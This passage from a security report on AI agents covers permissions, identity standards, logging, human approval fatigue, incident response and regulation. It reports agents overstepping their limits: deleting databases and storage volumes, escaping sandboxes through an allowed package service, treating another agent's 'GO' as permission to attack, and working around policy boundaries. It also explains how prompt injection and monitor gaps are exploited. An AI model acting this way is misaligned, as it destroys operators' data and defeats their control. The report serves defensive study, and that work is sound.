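The helper cannot move money, but it can still cause an incorrect refund. If the customer has typed a note into the order form saying that the kettle cost £200, and the helper passes this on as fact, the agent may refund that amount. Narrowing the helper's permissions does not make its answers reliable, so the refund server should get the price directly from the sales records.

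### Instructions and allow-lists

Many companies write limits into the agent's instructions, such as "never refund more than £200". A company can also set limits in ordinary software outside the model. For example, an allow-list names the tools, actions or addresses that the agent may use, and the software blocks everything else.

An instruction works only if the model's output follows it, and everything else the model reads can also influence that output. Replit's agent deleted the database despite Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters. An allow-list applies regardless of the model's output, because software checks each request against the list and blocks any that isn't on it.

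The OpenID Foundation complains that developers often rely on prompts to enforce rules when they could use ordinary, testable code. It recommends using both but relying more on the code. It also argues that training alone is not enough, since even a model that resisted every prompt injection would be unsafe if it had excessive privileges or credentials that nobody could audit.

Instructions are still useful for judgements that no list can express. A company can use a list to cap refunds at £200, but the agent has to judge whether a complaint is honest and whether an apology would be more appropriate than money.

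Allow-lists are also safer than lists of forbidden actions, because they block actions nobody thought of. Whoever writes a list of forbidden actions has to think of every dangerous one. At PocketOS, for example, a rule against destructive git commands did not cover deleting a storage volume through Railway.

An allow-list is only as restrictive as its broadest entry. In OpenAI's tests, agents got onto the internet through the one package service their sandboxes could reach. A tool that runs any command or database query is a similar loophole, because allowing it allows thousands of different actions. A narrow entry such as "refund this order" is much better than "query the payments database".

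### Which standards are ready?

The design does not depend on a single product. Its parts correspond to separate standards, some of which companies have used for years, while others are still drafts:

| Standard | Fault it repairs | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | People give agents their passwords, because they have no way to lend limited access | Published standard; MCP builds on its draft successor, OAuth 2.1 |
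| SPIFFE | Running programs have no identity of their own and rely on fixed keys | In wide use |
| WIMSE | A program's identity gets lost between different systems | Several drafts |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) | Applications connect to each other without the company's login service seeing it | Working-group draft |
| Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) | Permissions are too coarse, for example "refunds" instead of "up to £200 on this order" | Published standard |
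| Transaction Tokens | The person and the task disappear from a chain of requests | Draft with working-group agreement |
| DPoP | Anyone who copies a token can use it | Published standard |
| AuthZEN | Every application has its own way of asking for a decision | Final specification; additions for agents are drafts |
| MCP authorisation rules | A server accepts or passes on a token meant for another server | Current since July 2026, but optional |
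| Agent Control Standard | Security tools have no common place to step in while an agent works | Early version, 0.1.0 |

A company with one agent and one outside service can build much of the design from published standards. NIST makes this point about tokens issued on demand, tightly limited and tied to one recipient. The standards have bigger gaps for chains of agents and connections between companies.

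ID-JAG covers one of those connections, in which one application needs a user's data from another. Normally, the user approves a direct link between the two applications, and that link isn't visible to the company's login service. Under the draft *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the first application asks the login service for a signed grant and presents it to the second application's authorisation server, which still decides what access to give. The company can then allow or refuse such links centrally, but the user no longer approves each one, so the company has to get its policy right.

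In June, Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced an optional MCP extension with a similar aim. InfoQ (2026) lists support in Anthropic's Claude products and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, and on servers from companies including Atlassian, Canva and Figma. Companies using those products can therefore control access centrally, even though the wider standards work continues.

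The working group has agreed on the text of Transaction Tokens, a proposed internet standard, and planned to send it in December 2026 to the steering group that approves such standards. The most important rule for agents is that a new token's permissions must not exceed those of the token it came from. If the issuing service cannot determine what the original token allowed, it must refuse to issue the new one.

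NIST hopes that Transaction Tokens will help narrow authority as agents delegate work, but the draft does not ensure this at every step. Services normally pass the same token on unchanged. In the kettle example, the helper would receive a token that still described a £200 refund, unless the agent first exchanged it for a narrower one. The draft permits such exchanges and forbids any that widen the permissions, but a replacement may last longer than the original. Tulshibagwale and colleagues advise limiting how often a service allows this. The tokens also work only within one organisation's group of trusted systems, so a helper at another company would need a different arrangement.

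A proposed extension, the IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), adds separate fields for the agent that acts and the person or system that started the work. In the shop, every service in the chain could then see both the refund agent and the manager, including the payments database, which could previously identify only the refund server.

WIMSE, short for Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments, is further behind. The IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* lists separate drafts for the architecture, the identifiers and the credentials. *WISME Architecture*, a set of slides by Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig for an IETF meeting, lists the working group's final review only as a possible next step. Meanwhile, a company can use SPIFFE's identifiers, which Kasselman and colleagues treat as a mature version of the WIMSE ones.

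Outside services may not accept an agent's credentials, even if the company has given it good ones. In August 2026, API Evangelist, a site that catalogues programming interfaces, found only 13 providers that declared support for mutual TLS, in which both sides of a connection present certificates. An agent's certificate may therefore work inside the company while an outside supplier requires an API key.

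AuthZEN is further along. The OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) reports that members voted 81 to 1 in January, with 25 abstentions, for the interface through which an application requests a decision from a policy service. The interface standardises the request and the response, but companies still have to write the rules. A draft addition lets MCP tools declare which checks a request must pass, so that a gateway can get the right decision without custom code for each tool.

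The July 2026 changes to MCP's authorisation rules were mostly clarifications. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six changes and finds that none introduces a new concept. One reinforces the rule that a client should use its credentials only with the authorisation server that issued them.

Tokens take effect when an agent contacts another system, but a company may want to stop the agent earlier, for instance when it is about to put customer data into a request. The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, defines points inside an agent platform where outside software can inspect what is happening and enforce a policy.

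Pillar Security, a founding contributor, argues that without such a standard each security company builds controls that work only within its own products. The standard's launch announcement on Business Wire describes it as open source and not controlled by any single company. Microsoft's separate Agent Control Specification is also abbreviated to ACS, so a supplier that claims "ACS support" should explain which one it means.

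### Can permissions control how an agent uses its access?

A reader commented under NIST's post, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." In the kettle example, the £200 limit stops the agent from paying £5,000, but not from paying £200 when the shop owes £60.

More precise permissions can turn some limits on how an agent uses its access into limits on what it can access. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) let a token describe an action in detail, including the order, the amount and the recipient. Rosomakho et al. (2026) go further, proposing that a service answer a sensitive request with a challenge describing that exact operation. The client would take the challenge to an authorisation server, which would obtain any approval needed and issue a token for that operation. An agent with approval to refund a kettle could not then use that approval to refund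 a toaster.

This works for payments and deletions, which software can describe exactly, but less well for reading. Once an agent has read the board's minutes, no access rule determines which parts go into its next summary.

Two reasonable permissions can also be dangerous together. An agent might be allowed to read confidential documents and to email people outside the company. Hidden instructions could then make it send one of those documents to a stranger, and both permission checks would succeed. The OpenID Foundation warns about a similar combination, in which one agent can access email, another can access the finance system, and a third can impersonate both.

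One remedy is to make the second permission depend on what the agent has already done. An agent that has opened a confidential document could lose the right to email outsiders until its task ends. Microsoft's specification provides for such checks, using labels on data and clearances for tools. The checks depend on correct labels and on software that acts on them, and in the Copilot incident the product ignored a correct label.

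The £200 limit caps how much an unfair refund can cost, although it does not determine whether a refund is fair. The reader who commented on NIST's post therefore goes too far in concluding that permissions cannot control agents' actions.

### When nobody knows what the task will need

The formula requires someone to write the task's grant, but people often start a task without knowing what it will involve. In a February concept paper, NIST asked how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn the task into a list of permissions before the agent requests any, but their proposal doesn't cover how to do this.

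Limits are fairly easy to set for routine work. The shop can write one template for all refund tasks that restricts the agent to one customer and one order each time and caps the refund at the price paid. A request such as "find out why sales fell in March" has no obvious template, because the answer might be in the sales records, the advertising budget or the complaints inbox. For such a task, the company could give the agent broad access to read less sensitive data, but no right to change anything.

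A model could draft the grant, but an attacker could then try to influence the draft. It would be safer if the model planned before reading any outside text and fixed rules capped what it could request. If the shop sets the £200 limit before the customer's email arrives, nothing in the email can raise it.

An agent can also start with few permissions and request more as it needs them, as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows. But its permissions tend to accumulate. Under MCP, a client that needs another permission is supposed to request it together with those it requested earlier, so that it does not lose access it may need again. An agent that reads an order, issues a refund and then corrects an address can end up with a token for all three actions. If it reads a malicious email an hour later, all three are available to the attacker.

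Access can also widen when an MCP server does not specify which permissions a request needs. Under the MCP standard, the client should then ask for every permission on the server's published list. That list is meant to contain only basic permissions, but the server's operator decides what goes on it.

MCP's approach therefore conflicts with the rule for Transaction Tokens, under which a replacement token may keep or lose permissions but never gain them. A company can use both if it grants permissions separately for each task. The agent may collect permissions during the kettle task, but it starts its next task without them.

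### When limits block useful work

A tight limit will sometimes stop an agent from doing something the company wants done. A plain refusal can also make matters worse, because the agent may look for a way around it. Nick Davis of Okta, in a statement published by the OpenID Foundation (2026), says that agents that hit a policy boundary now work around it in increasingly complex ways. The tests at OpenAI and AISI suggest how far agents can go to get around limits when they have tasks they cannot finish.

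In June the foundation's AuthZEN group approved a draft that adds a third answer to yes and no, in effect "not yet". If an agent tries to make a supplier payment above its threshold, the policy service refuses for now but returns a list of what is missing, such as a manager's approval. The agent keeps a reference to the request and can do other work or stop. Once the manager approves, the policy service checks the request again, and the payment goes ahead only if it passes.

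The second decision matters because circumstances may change while the manager is deciding. For example, the supplier might change its bank details. This draft gives an agent a legitimate next step but does not force the agent to take it, so the company still has to block the other routes.

Experiments can measure whether limits protect a company without making its agents useless. Zhao and Lin did this in office tests of the models' own judgement, where a short checklist made the agents safer while they still did their work.

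That test environment did not block improper calls, so the results do not show how much work agents could still do under a strict policy service. A company can measure this for its own rules by running them on past requests, including some it should have refused. It then counts the bad requests the rules allow and the good ones they block.

Suppose the shop handled 1,000 legitimate refunds last month, of which 50 were above £200 and 10 above £500. With a £200 limit, staff would have to approve 50 refunds, which would take about four hours at five minutes each. Raising the limit to £500 would cut this to 50 minutes, but an agent misled during a single task could then cost the shop £500 instead of £200. The shop can also vary the limit, for example by setting it at £500 for customers with a long history and £50 for orders placed the same day.

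## How can a company protect the surrounding systems and catch misuse?

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do, but an intruder who takes over the AI gateway can use the gateway's own access. Microsoft investigated three such break-ins and in August 2026 published advice, most of it ordinary server security, on protecting gateways, retrieval systems and workflow tools.

### Which step of a break-in each measure stops

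Microsoft tells companies to treat gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores". Security teams use "Tier 0" to mean the systems that control access to everything else, such as the central login service. Usually only a few administrators can access them.

| Measure | Step it stops or slows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep management pages off the internet and require a login everywhere | An outsider reaching the faulty software at all | Attackers already inside the network |
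| Patch quickly | Entry through a published flaw | Unpublished flaws, and keys that attackers copied earlier |
| Keep provider keys in a managed secret store, not in the gateway's own settings | Copying every key by reading those settings | An intruder who controls the gateway may request keys in its name |
| Give each team its own virtual key with a spending limit | Running up a large bill with a stolen key | Anyone with the master key can raise the limits |
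| Restrict the gateway's database rights and put the database on a private network | Using a stolen database password to copy more records | The records the gateway needs for its work |
| Block outgoing connections except to approved addresses | Fetching more malicious programs, sending keys out, mining | Misuse of an approved address |
| Replace exposed keys | Using copied keys after the break-in | Hidden code that copies the new keys too |

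Keeping the three systems off the internet would probably have prevented all three break-ins, since Microsoft thinks each began at an exposed service. Staff can still reach a private gateway through the company's internal network.

The rule on outgoing connections works at several later steps in the attack. The LiteLLM attackers tried one download method after another in case some were blocked. A network rule applies to every download tool, whereas removing one tool from the server would not have stopped them. Records of outgoing connections can also give early warning. In the RAGFlow attack, the server contacted an outside address several days before the attackers ran their own code.

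The same measures suit MCP servers. For example, the shop's refund server only needs to reach the authorisation server and the payment system, so the company can block all its other connections. The company should also switch on authorisation, which the MCP standard leaves optional.

### What one stolen key can cost

Suppose 20 teams share one master key with no spending limit, and a thief copies it. At the pace of the campaign CrowdStrike observed, and again assuming one cent per request, the thief would spend about $1,000 a minute. The company could instead give each team its own key that stops working after $500 of spending in a day.

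| | Unlimited master key | One of 20 team keys |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can cost in one day | No set limit; $1.44 million at this rate | $500 |
| Most it can cost over a three-day weekend | No set limit; $4.32 million at this rate | $1,500 |
| Teams that lose access when the company cancels it | 20 | 1 |

The provider would probably step in long before the bill reached $1 million, but the company should not depend on that. Even a thief with all 20 team keys could spend at most $10,000 a day.

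At this rate the thief would use up a team's $500 in 30 seconds, and the team's own agents would then stop until the next day. An alert at half the limit would come only 15 seconds earlier, so the company also needs a limit on requests per minute.

The caps apply only to the gateway's virtual keys. An intruder who copies the provider's real key can bypass them by sending requests straight to the provider, so the company needs a second limit on its provider account. Neither limit protects data, since an intruder might need only a few cheap requests to read a confidential document through a connected tool.

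### What a usable log records

A log should let an investigator establish what happened and whether anyone had allowed it. For the kettle refund, a useful entry would contain at least six facts:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Person | The support employee who made the request |
| Agent | The refund agent, and which running copy of it |
| Task | Refund the customer's broken kettle |
| Action | Pay $60; the payment system accepted |
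| Resource | The kettle order in the payments database |
| Grant | Up to $60 on this order, for ten minutes |

Many systems log the action and the resource but not the task or the grant. In the earlier example of an authority failure, the agent also refunded two older orders. In such a log, those payments would look like normal refunds.

Each log entry should identify the token by a reference number. If the entry included the token itself, anyone who could read the log could use the token. NIST lists logs among the places where companies leave credentials unprotected. The log should also record refused requests, and the agent's account should not have permission to edit or delete entries.

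Records of what an agent did have to come from the software that carries out its actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a recorder that captures each call an agent makes, with its exact inputs and effects, and never uses the agent's own description. The recorder also tracks which files came from which. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine unless the log connects the report to the raw rows.

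In tests, a monitor built on such records detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, one agent's rate of completed unsafe actions fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the agent also finished slightly less of its legitimate work. When records are incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown" and the action does not go ahead.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of people who work with coding agents, found that only 20% logged or audited the agents' actions.

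### Which signals point to misuse

A gateway has little reason to open a command line, download a program, search its own settings for passwords or connect to a bare numerical address. Microsoft advises security teams to look for several of these signs together, since an administrator doing maintenance may cause any one of them. If three unrelated signs each appeared innocently on one day in 50, all three would appear on the same day only once in 125,000 days. Maintenance can cause several at once, so false alarms would be much more common than that, but staff can check an alert against the list of planned work.

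Other signs of misuse apply to agents, such as an agent getting a refusal and then reaching the same result another way, changing its own permissions, or using a credential that nobody issued for its task. Another sign is a credential suddenly being used for something new. The first attempt to delete a storage volume with PocketOS's domain token, for example, should have been blocked, because an alarm alone would have come too late.

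Alerts are of little use if nobody connects them in time. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that alerts appeared during the July attack, but their severity was not raised as it should have been and they were not connected while the attack was running. Hugging Face credits its detection to software that uses language models to sort alerts and link related ones, but by then the attackers had moved through its internal systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI, which had missed its own warnings for weeks, plans to centralise its incident response, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

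### How much can one person approve?

Many companies rely on a person to approve an agent's actions. NIST warns that this carries a severe risk of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. It compares this to an attack in which a thief who has someone's password keeps sending them login confirmation requests until they accept one.

If an employee's agents send 300 approval requests a day and each takes 20 seconds to review, the employee spends 100 minutes a day reviewing them. An employee who starts skimming each request in two seconds spends only ten minutes, but the company's records still show 300 human approvals.

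Anthropic, which has a product to promote, ran the largest test of how well people review agents' permission requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code with an agent. Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, which it was making the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

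The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding their employer's live systems might do better. But the gap is very large. Only six of the testers caught a command that the automated check had missed, so requiring approval from both a person and the check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

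Reviewers approve fewer unsafe requests when they can see what an action would lead to. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers a mixture of safe and unsafe requests. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe ones, and a typical decision took 16.3 seconds. When the screen also showed the user's original restriction, the relevant history and the combined effect of the action, they approved 24.2%, and a typical decision took 33.2 seconds. Most of the improvement came from the extra facts, since volunteers approved 32.5% when the same facts appeared in a plain chronological list. The study was too small to establish that the difference in layout caused the rest of the improvement.

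The better screen also gives reviewers more work. At 33.2 seconds each, 300 requests would take 166 minutes. The volunteers knew that reviewing was their whole job, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. In an office, nearly all requests are harmless, which makes the rare unsafe one easier to miss, so Anthropic's result is probably the better guide to everyday use.

Long experience may make reviewers less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and their comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth to the latest. The agents' code may have improved over those months, which would justify some of the change. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and checking anyone with a long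 run of approvals.

### Approving plans or only irreversible actions

A company can ask the reviewer for fewer decisions. Suppose the 300 requests belong to 30 tasks, and 12 of them cannot be undone. With fewer decisions to make, the reviewer can spend a full minute on each.

| What the person approves | Decisions a day | Time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 300 | 20 seconds | 100 minutes |
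| One plan per task | 30 | 1 minute | 30 minutes |
| Only irreversible actions | 12 | 1 minute | 12 minutes |
| Plans and irreversible actions | 42 | 1 minute | 42 minutes |

People seem to take an agent's plans more seriously than its individual requests. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its coding agent proposes, but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste or design, so they don't show that people find 13 times as many dangers in plans. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from 48 people who supervised agents on live websites. Strategies based on plans were associated with fewer problematic actions, but people's ability to stop such an action once it was visible did not improve as much.

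The person approves the plan before the agent has read the customer's email, so hidden instructions in the email can still change what the agent does next. The test does not address this weakness. To counter it, software has to block any action outside the approved plan. NIST mentions "flight plans" of this kind as one remedy for consent fatigue.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions takes the least time, but the agent has to ask before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls asking afterwards "notification rather than control". The company also has to identify correctly which actions are irreversible. Deleting a file may be reversible if there is a good backup, but showing a confidential file to an outsider is not. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests making more actions reversible, for instance by having agents write drafts instead of sending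 messages and move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them.

Another option is to let people write standing rules in advance, but in one test this worked less well than asking them to approve each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and these rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the first group did.

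The rules themselves did little harm. People in the rules group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The group asked to approve every action accepted 40% of the excessive ones. In a third group, a model picked out all seven excessive actions for human review, and people still approved 46%. Fewer prompts do not guarantee more careful answers, although some of these actions were mild. For example, everyone in the rules group who was asked whether the assistant could phone the airport to confirm a flight said yes.

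Approving plans and irreversible actions together looks like the best of these options. In the example it takes 42 minutes a day, and the two decisions catch different mistakes. But nobody has tested the combination against the others in a working company. A company could test this itself by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic's researchers did, and counting how many reviewers reject it. Reviewers will learn to approve requests if their managers complain about every delay, so they also need enough time, training and authority to refuse, as Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends.

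### Stopping an agent and recovering

When something goes wrong, the company has to cut off the agent's access as well as stop the program. It should stop the authorisation server from issuing the agent new tokens, cancel its refresh tokens, shut down every running copy and do the same for any helpers. Tokens already in use may keep working until they expire, because some servers check only the signature and the expiry date, but the wait is short if tokens last ten minutes. If the agent uses an API key that never expires, somebody has to cancel it at each service that accepts it, which is much easier if the register of agents lists those services.

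Staff should save the logs and a copy of the affected machine before they rebuild it, or they may destroy the evidence of what the intruder took. They also have to remove any hidden code before they enter new keys, as the RAGFlow break-in shows.

Backups have to be out of the agent's reach. If the credential that can delete a database can also delete its backups, one mistake can remove both. A company can keep copies in a separate account whose credentials the agent never sees, and delay any deletion there. It also needs to practise restoring them. PocketOS had to restore from a backup that was three months old, whereas a daily copy would have limited its loss to a day's bookings. Backups cannot undo the sending of an email or the disclosure of a document to an outsider.

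In a simple rehearsal, the security team picks an agent, pretends it has started deleting records on a Sunday night, and measures how long it takes to find the agent's owner, revoke its access and restore the data. The team will also learn whether the person on duty is allowed to stop an important agent without a manager's approval.

Hugging Face's response shows the value of revoking stolen credentials before anyone knows who took them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company on 20 July to have some exposed Hugging Face credentials revoked. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realised that its own agents had caused the break-in.

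### When hosted models refused to analyse the attack

Hugging Face also had to work out what the attackers had done. Its log held 17,613 actions, which *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, the company's report, groups into about 6,280 clusters. At one minute per action, one person would have needed about 294 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read the whole log.

Staff turned to language models hosted by outside providers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

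The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The Beijing company Z.ai had released it only in mid-June, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face used the model to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. The log contained stolen credentials, and none of them left the company's systems during the analysis.

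Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need it. It also says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and that it is sharing its feedback with the providers. Alternatively, some providers offer trusted access to verified defenders. OpenAI (2026) accepted Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme for security work, but only after the attack. A company can apply for such access in advance, but would still have to send its logs to the provider.

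A company that runs its own model needs suitable hardware and staff who can use it, which a small firm may not have. The company should also check the model's main conclusions against the original log, because an attacker can plant misleading text in the entries. A model reading 17,000 entries is as open to prompt injection as any other agent.

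## What do governments and standards bodies ask for, and who is responsible?

By December 2026, government agencies in several countries had published advice on AI agents, but most of it was voluntary. The rules that companies must follow include the European Union's AI Act, data protection law and the accountability rules for banks, none of which was written mainly for agents.

| Document | Type | Status in December 2026 |
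|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | In force since August 2024, with duties starting in stages |
| UK and Australian rules on named managers | Binding on financial firms | In force |
| Joint guidance on agents from six cyber security agencies | Guidance | Published 1 May 2026 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Guidance | Published January 2026 |
| NIST's guidelines on protecting tokens | Guidance | Final since 15 September 2026 |
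| US practices for incidents in AI training and testing | Guidance | Version 1.0, October 2026 |
| NIST's project on agent identity | Work in progress | Still planned in November 2026 |

### What the six agencies recommend

The joint guidance is the first on agents from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest checking whether the company needs an agent, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. Insurers whose agents decide claims, like those the OpenID Foundation's members described, already use agents for work well outside these limits.

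The guidance contains more than 100 recommendations, many of which would apply to any software. An appendix lists 18 measures that companies should have in place before they introduce agents. Comparing that list with the main text helps to distinguish ordinary security measures from those the agencies recommend specifically for agents.

| Subject | Needed before any agent arrives | Added for agents |
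|---|---|---|
| Access | Least privilege, and credentials that expire with the job | Agents cannot change their own privileges |
| Approval | Existing management policies | Designers or operators decide which actions need a person's approval, never the agent |
| Records | Monitoring for unusual behaviour | Agents cannot write to the logs, and a person reviews any request to delete them |
| Introduction | A study of likely threats | Agents start with little autonomy and gain or lose it according to results |
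| Suppliers | Checks on outside components | Tool descriptions avoid persuasive language |
| Testing | Rehearsals of incident response | Regular tests of whether an agent can get around its safeguards |

The rule on persuasive language exists because agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

The agencies are less consistent about high-stakes work. They advise against using agents for it, but also propose an approval system in which several agents must agree to a moderately risky action, and a high-stakes action also needs a person's approval. Agreement between agents may add little protection. Two checkers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but may both miss the full 10% if they run on the same model and have the same blind spot. In OpenAI's tests, one agent treated another's "GO" as permission to attack.

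The agencies also tell companies to define legal accountability for an agent's mistakes in their own policies, but do not say which person or department should be accountable. The guidance gives the example of a chain of agents that wrongly approves a payment, and nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused the error. The agencies state that the guide is not legal advice and accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

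### What NIST has published since January

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) describes the request as a way to shape future government guidance. The February concept paper on agent identity came from another part of NIST and had a narrower aim. Also in February, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the law firm Pillsbury says covers standards for how agents from different suppliers work together and methods for testing them.

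Many of the questions Booth and colleagues asked in the concept paper are still hard to answer, such as how a company should treat information that an agent has combined. An employee may be allowed to see the pay range for each job grade and a list of who is on each grade. An agent that combines the two can give that employee a good estimate of everyone's salary, even though each permission looked harmless on its own.

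The proposed project covers agents that a company controls, but not agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a customer's personal agent asking a shop for a refund. NIST intends to produce a practice guide with worked examples, which its staff would build in a laboratory from products already on sale.

After the August post on weak identity practices, NIST published two more documents. In September, it finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens (NIST, 2026), and in October it published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). But the notice for a November talk by Galluzzo still described the demonstration project as planned, seven months after comments on the concept paper closed.

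The US government has a similar gap in its own systems. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a federal intelligence official, said in August that US agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

### The October practices for agents that overstep

NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* in October 2026, after the summer's testing incidents. "Super intelligence" is the document's term for advanced AI. The ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that use such agents.

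The agencies recommend several practices that address failures from the summer. One is telling agents which systems are off limits, which AISI had not done. Others are restricting communication between agents, and checking that containment works before restarting them, which might have kept OpenAI's agents from getting out a second time.

The document also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break explicit or implicit limits set by its operator. The harm need not involve hacking, so an unauthorised payment could qualify. A near-miss is an event that could easily have become a control incident.

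By this definition, the PocketOS deletion was a control incident, but the Copilot case probably was not, because a fault in Microsoft's code caused it. The agencies also exclude actions that result from prompt injection, because an attacker instructed the agent to take them. This separates misbehaviour by agents from outside attacks in the statistics. But a company that counted only control incidents would leave out an agent that emailed confidential files to a stranger after reading a malicious message, so it needs to count prompt injection attacks too.

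A shared definition would help make surveys compatible, although the agencies have left a common severity score for later work. The final three practices are to work with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly, but all of them are voluntary. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The playbook does tell organisations to set up a channel for outsiders to report harm, but a victim would first have to notice the intrusion and then work out whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face needed OpenAI's help with the second step.

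### What the EU and Singapore expect

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. A company's duties depend mainly on what it uses the AI for, and the strictest rules cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring and deciding who gets credit. A company would have few duties for an agent that books meeting rooms.

A company that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must monitor the system and suspend its use if the system appears to pose a serious risk. It must also keep any automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. That might be too short for some agent incidents, since Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident.

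A company that repurposes a general office agent to screen job applicants may become the system's "provider" under the Act, even if it did not build the model. It would then take on the heavier duty of showing that the system meets the high-risk requirements.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as hiring and credit, the duties would start by December 2027 at the latest. Companies therefore need to check the amended timetable as well as the original law.

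Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises companies to limit an agent's risks before using it, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It covers responsibility in more detail than the Five Eyes guidance, advising companies to divide duties among senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users, and to settle in contracts what each outside supplier will do.

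### Named managers at financial firms

Financial regulators already require certain people to answer for parts of a firm. Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can take action against that manager, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

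In its 2024 *AI Update*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority explained that a firm's use of AI falls under whichever senior manager is responsible for the activity. It has not created a separate senior role for AI. If a bank's agent handled card disputes, the head of retail banking might answer for the decision to use it and the operations chief for the systems it ran on. The bank would need to write down this division of responsibility before anything went wrong.

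Managers cannot pass this duty to a supplier. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system. It found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its supplier properly. The case did not involve AI, but a regulator could also ask whether a manager who relied on an agent vendor's assurances had taken reasonable steps.

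It is less clear what counts as reasonable for an agent whose actions are hard to predict. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year what assurance it expects senior managers to have about AI.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) has an operational risk standard, in force since July 2025, that makes a firm's board ultimately accountable for operational risk, including risk from outside suppliers. Firms must tell APRA about a serious operational incident within 72 hours. APRA also helps run the Financial Accountability Regime, which requires firms to name the executives responsible for areas such as technology. If one of these executives fails in their duties, the firm must reduce that executive's variable pay.

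These rules ensure that somebody at a bank is responsible for an agent, but not that this person understands it. They also don't apply to most other companies, which can let a department introduce an agent without naming anyone responsible for it.

### Who answers when a product ignores a customer's rule?

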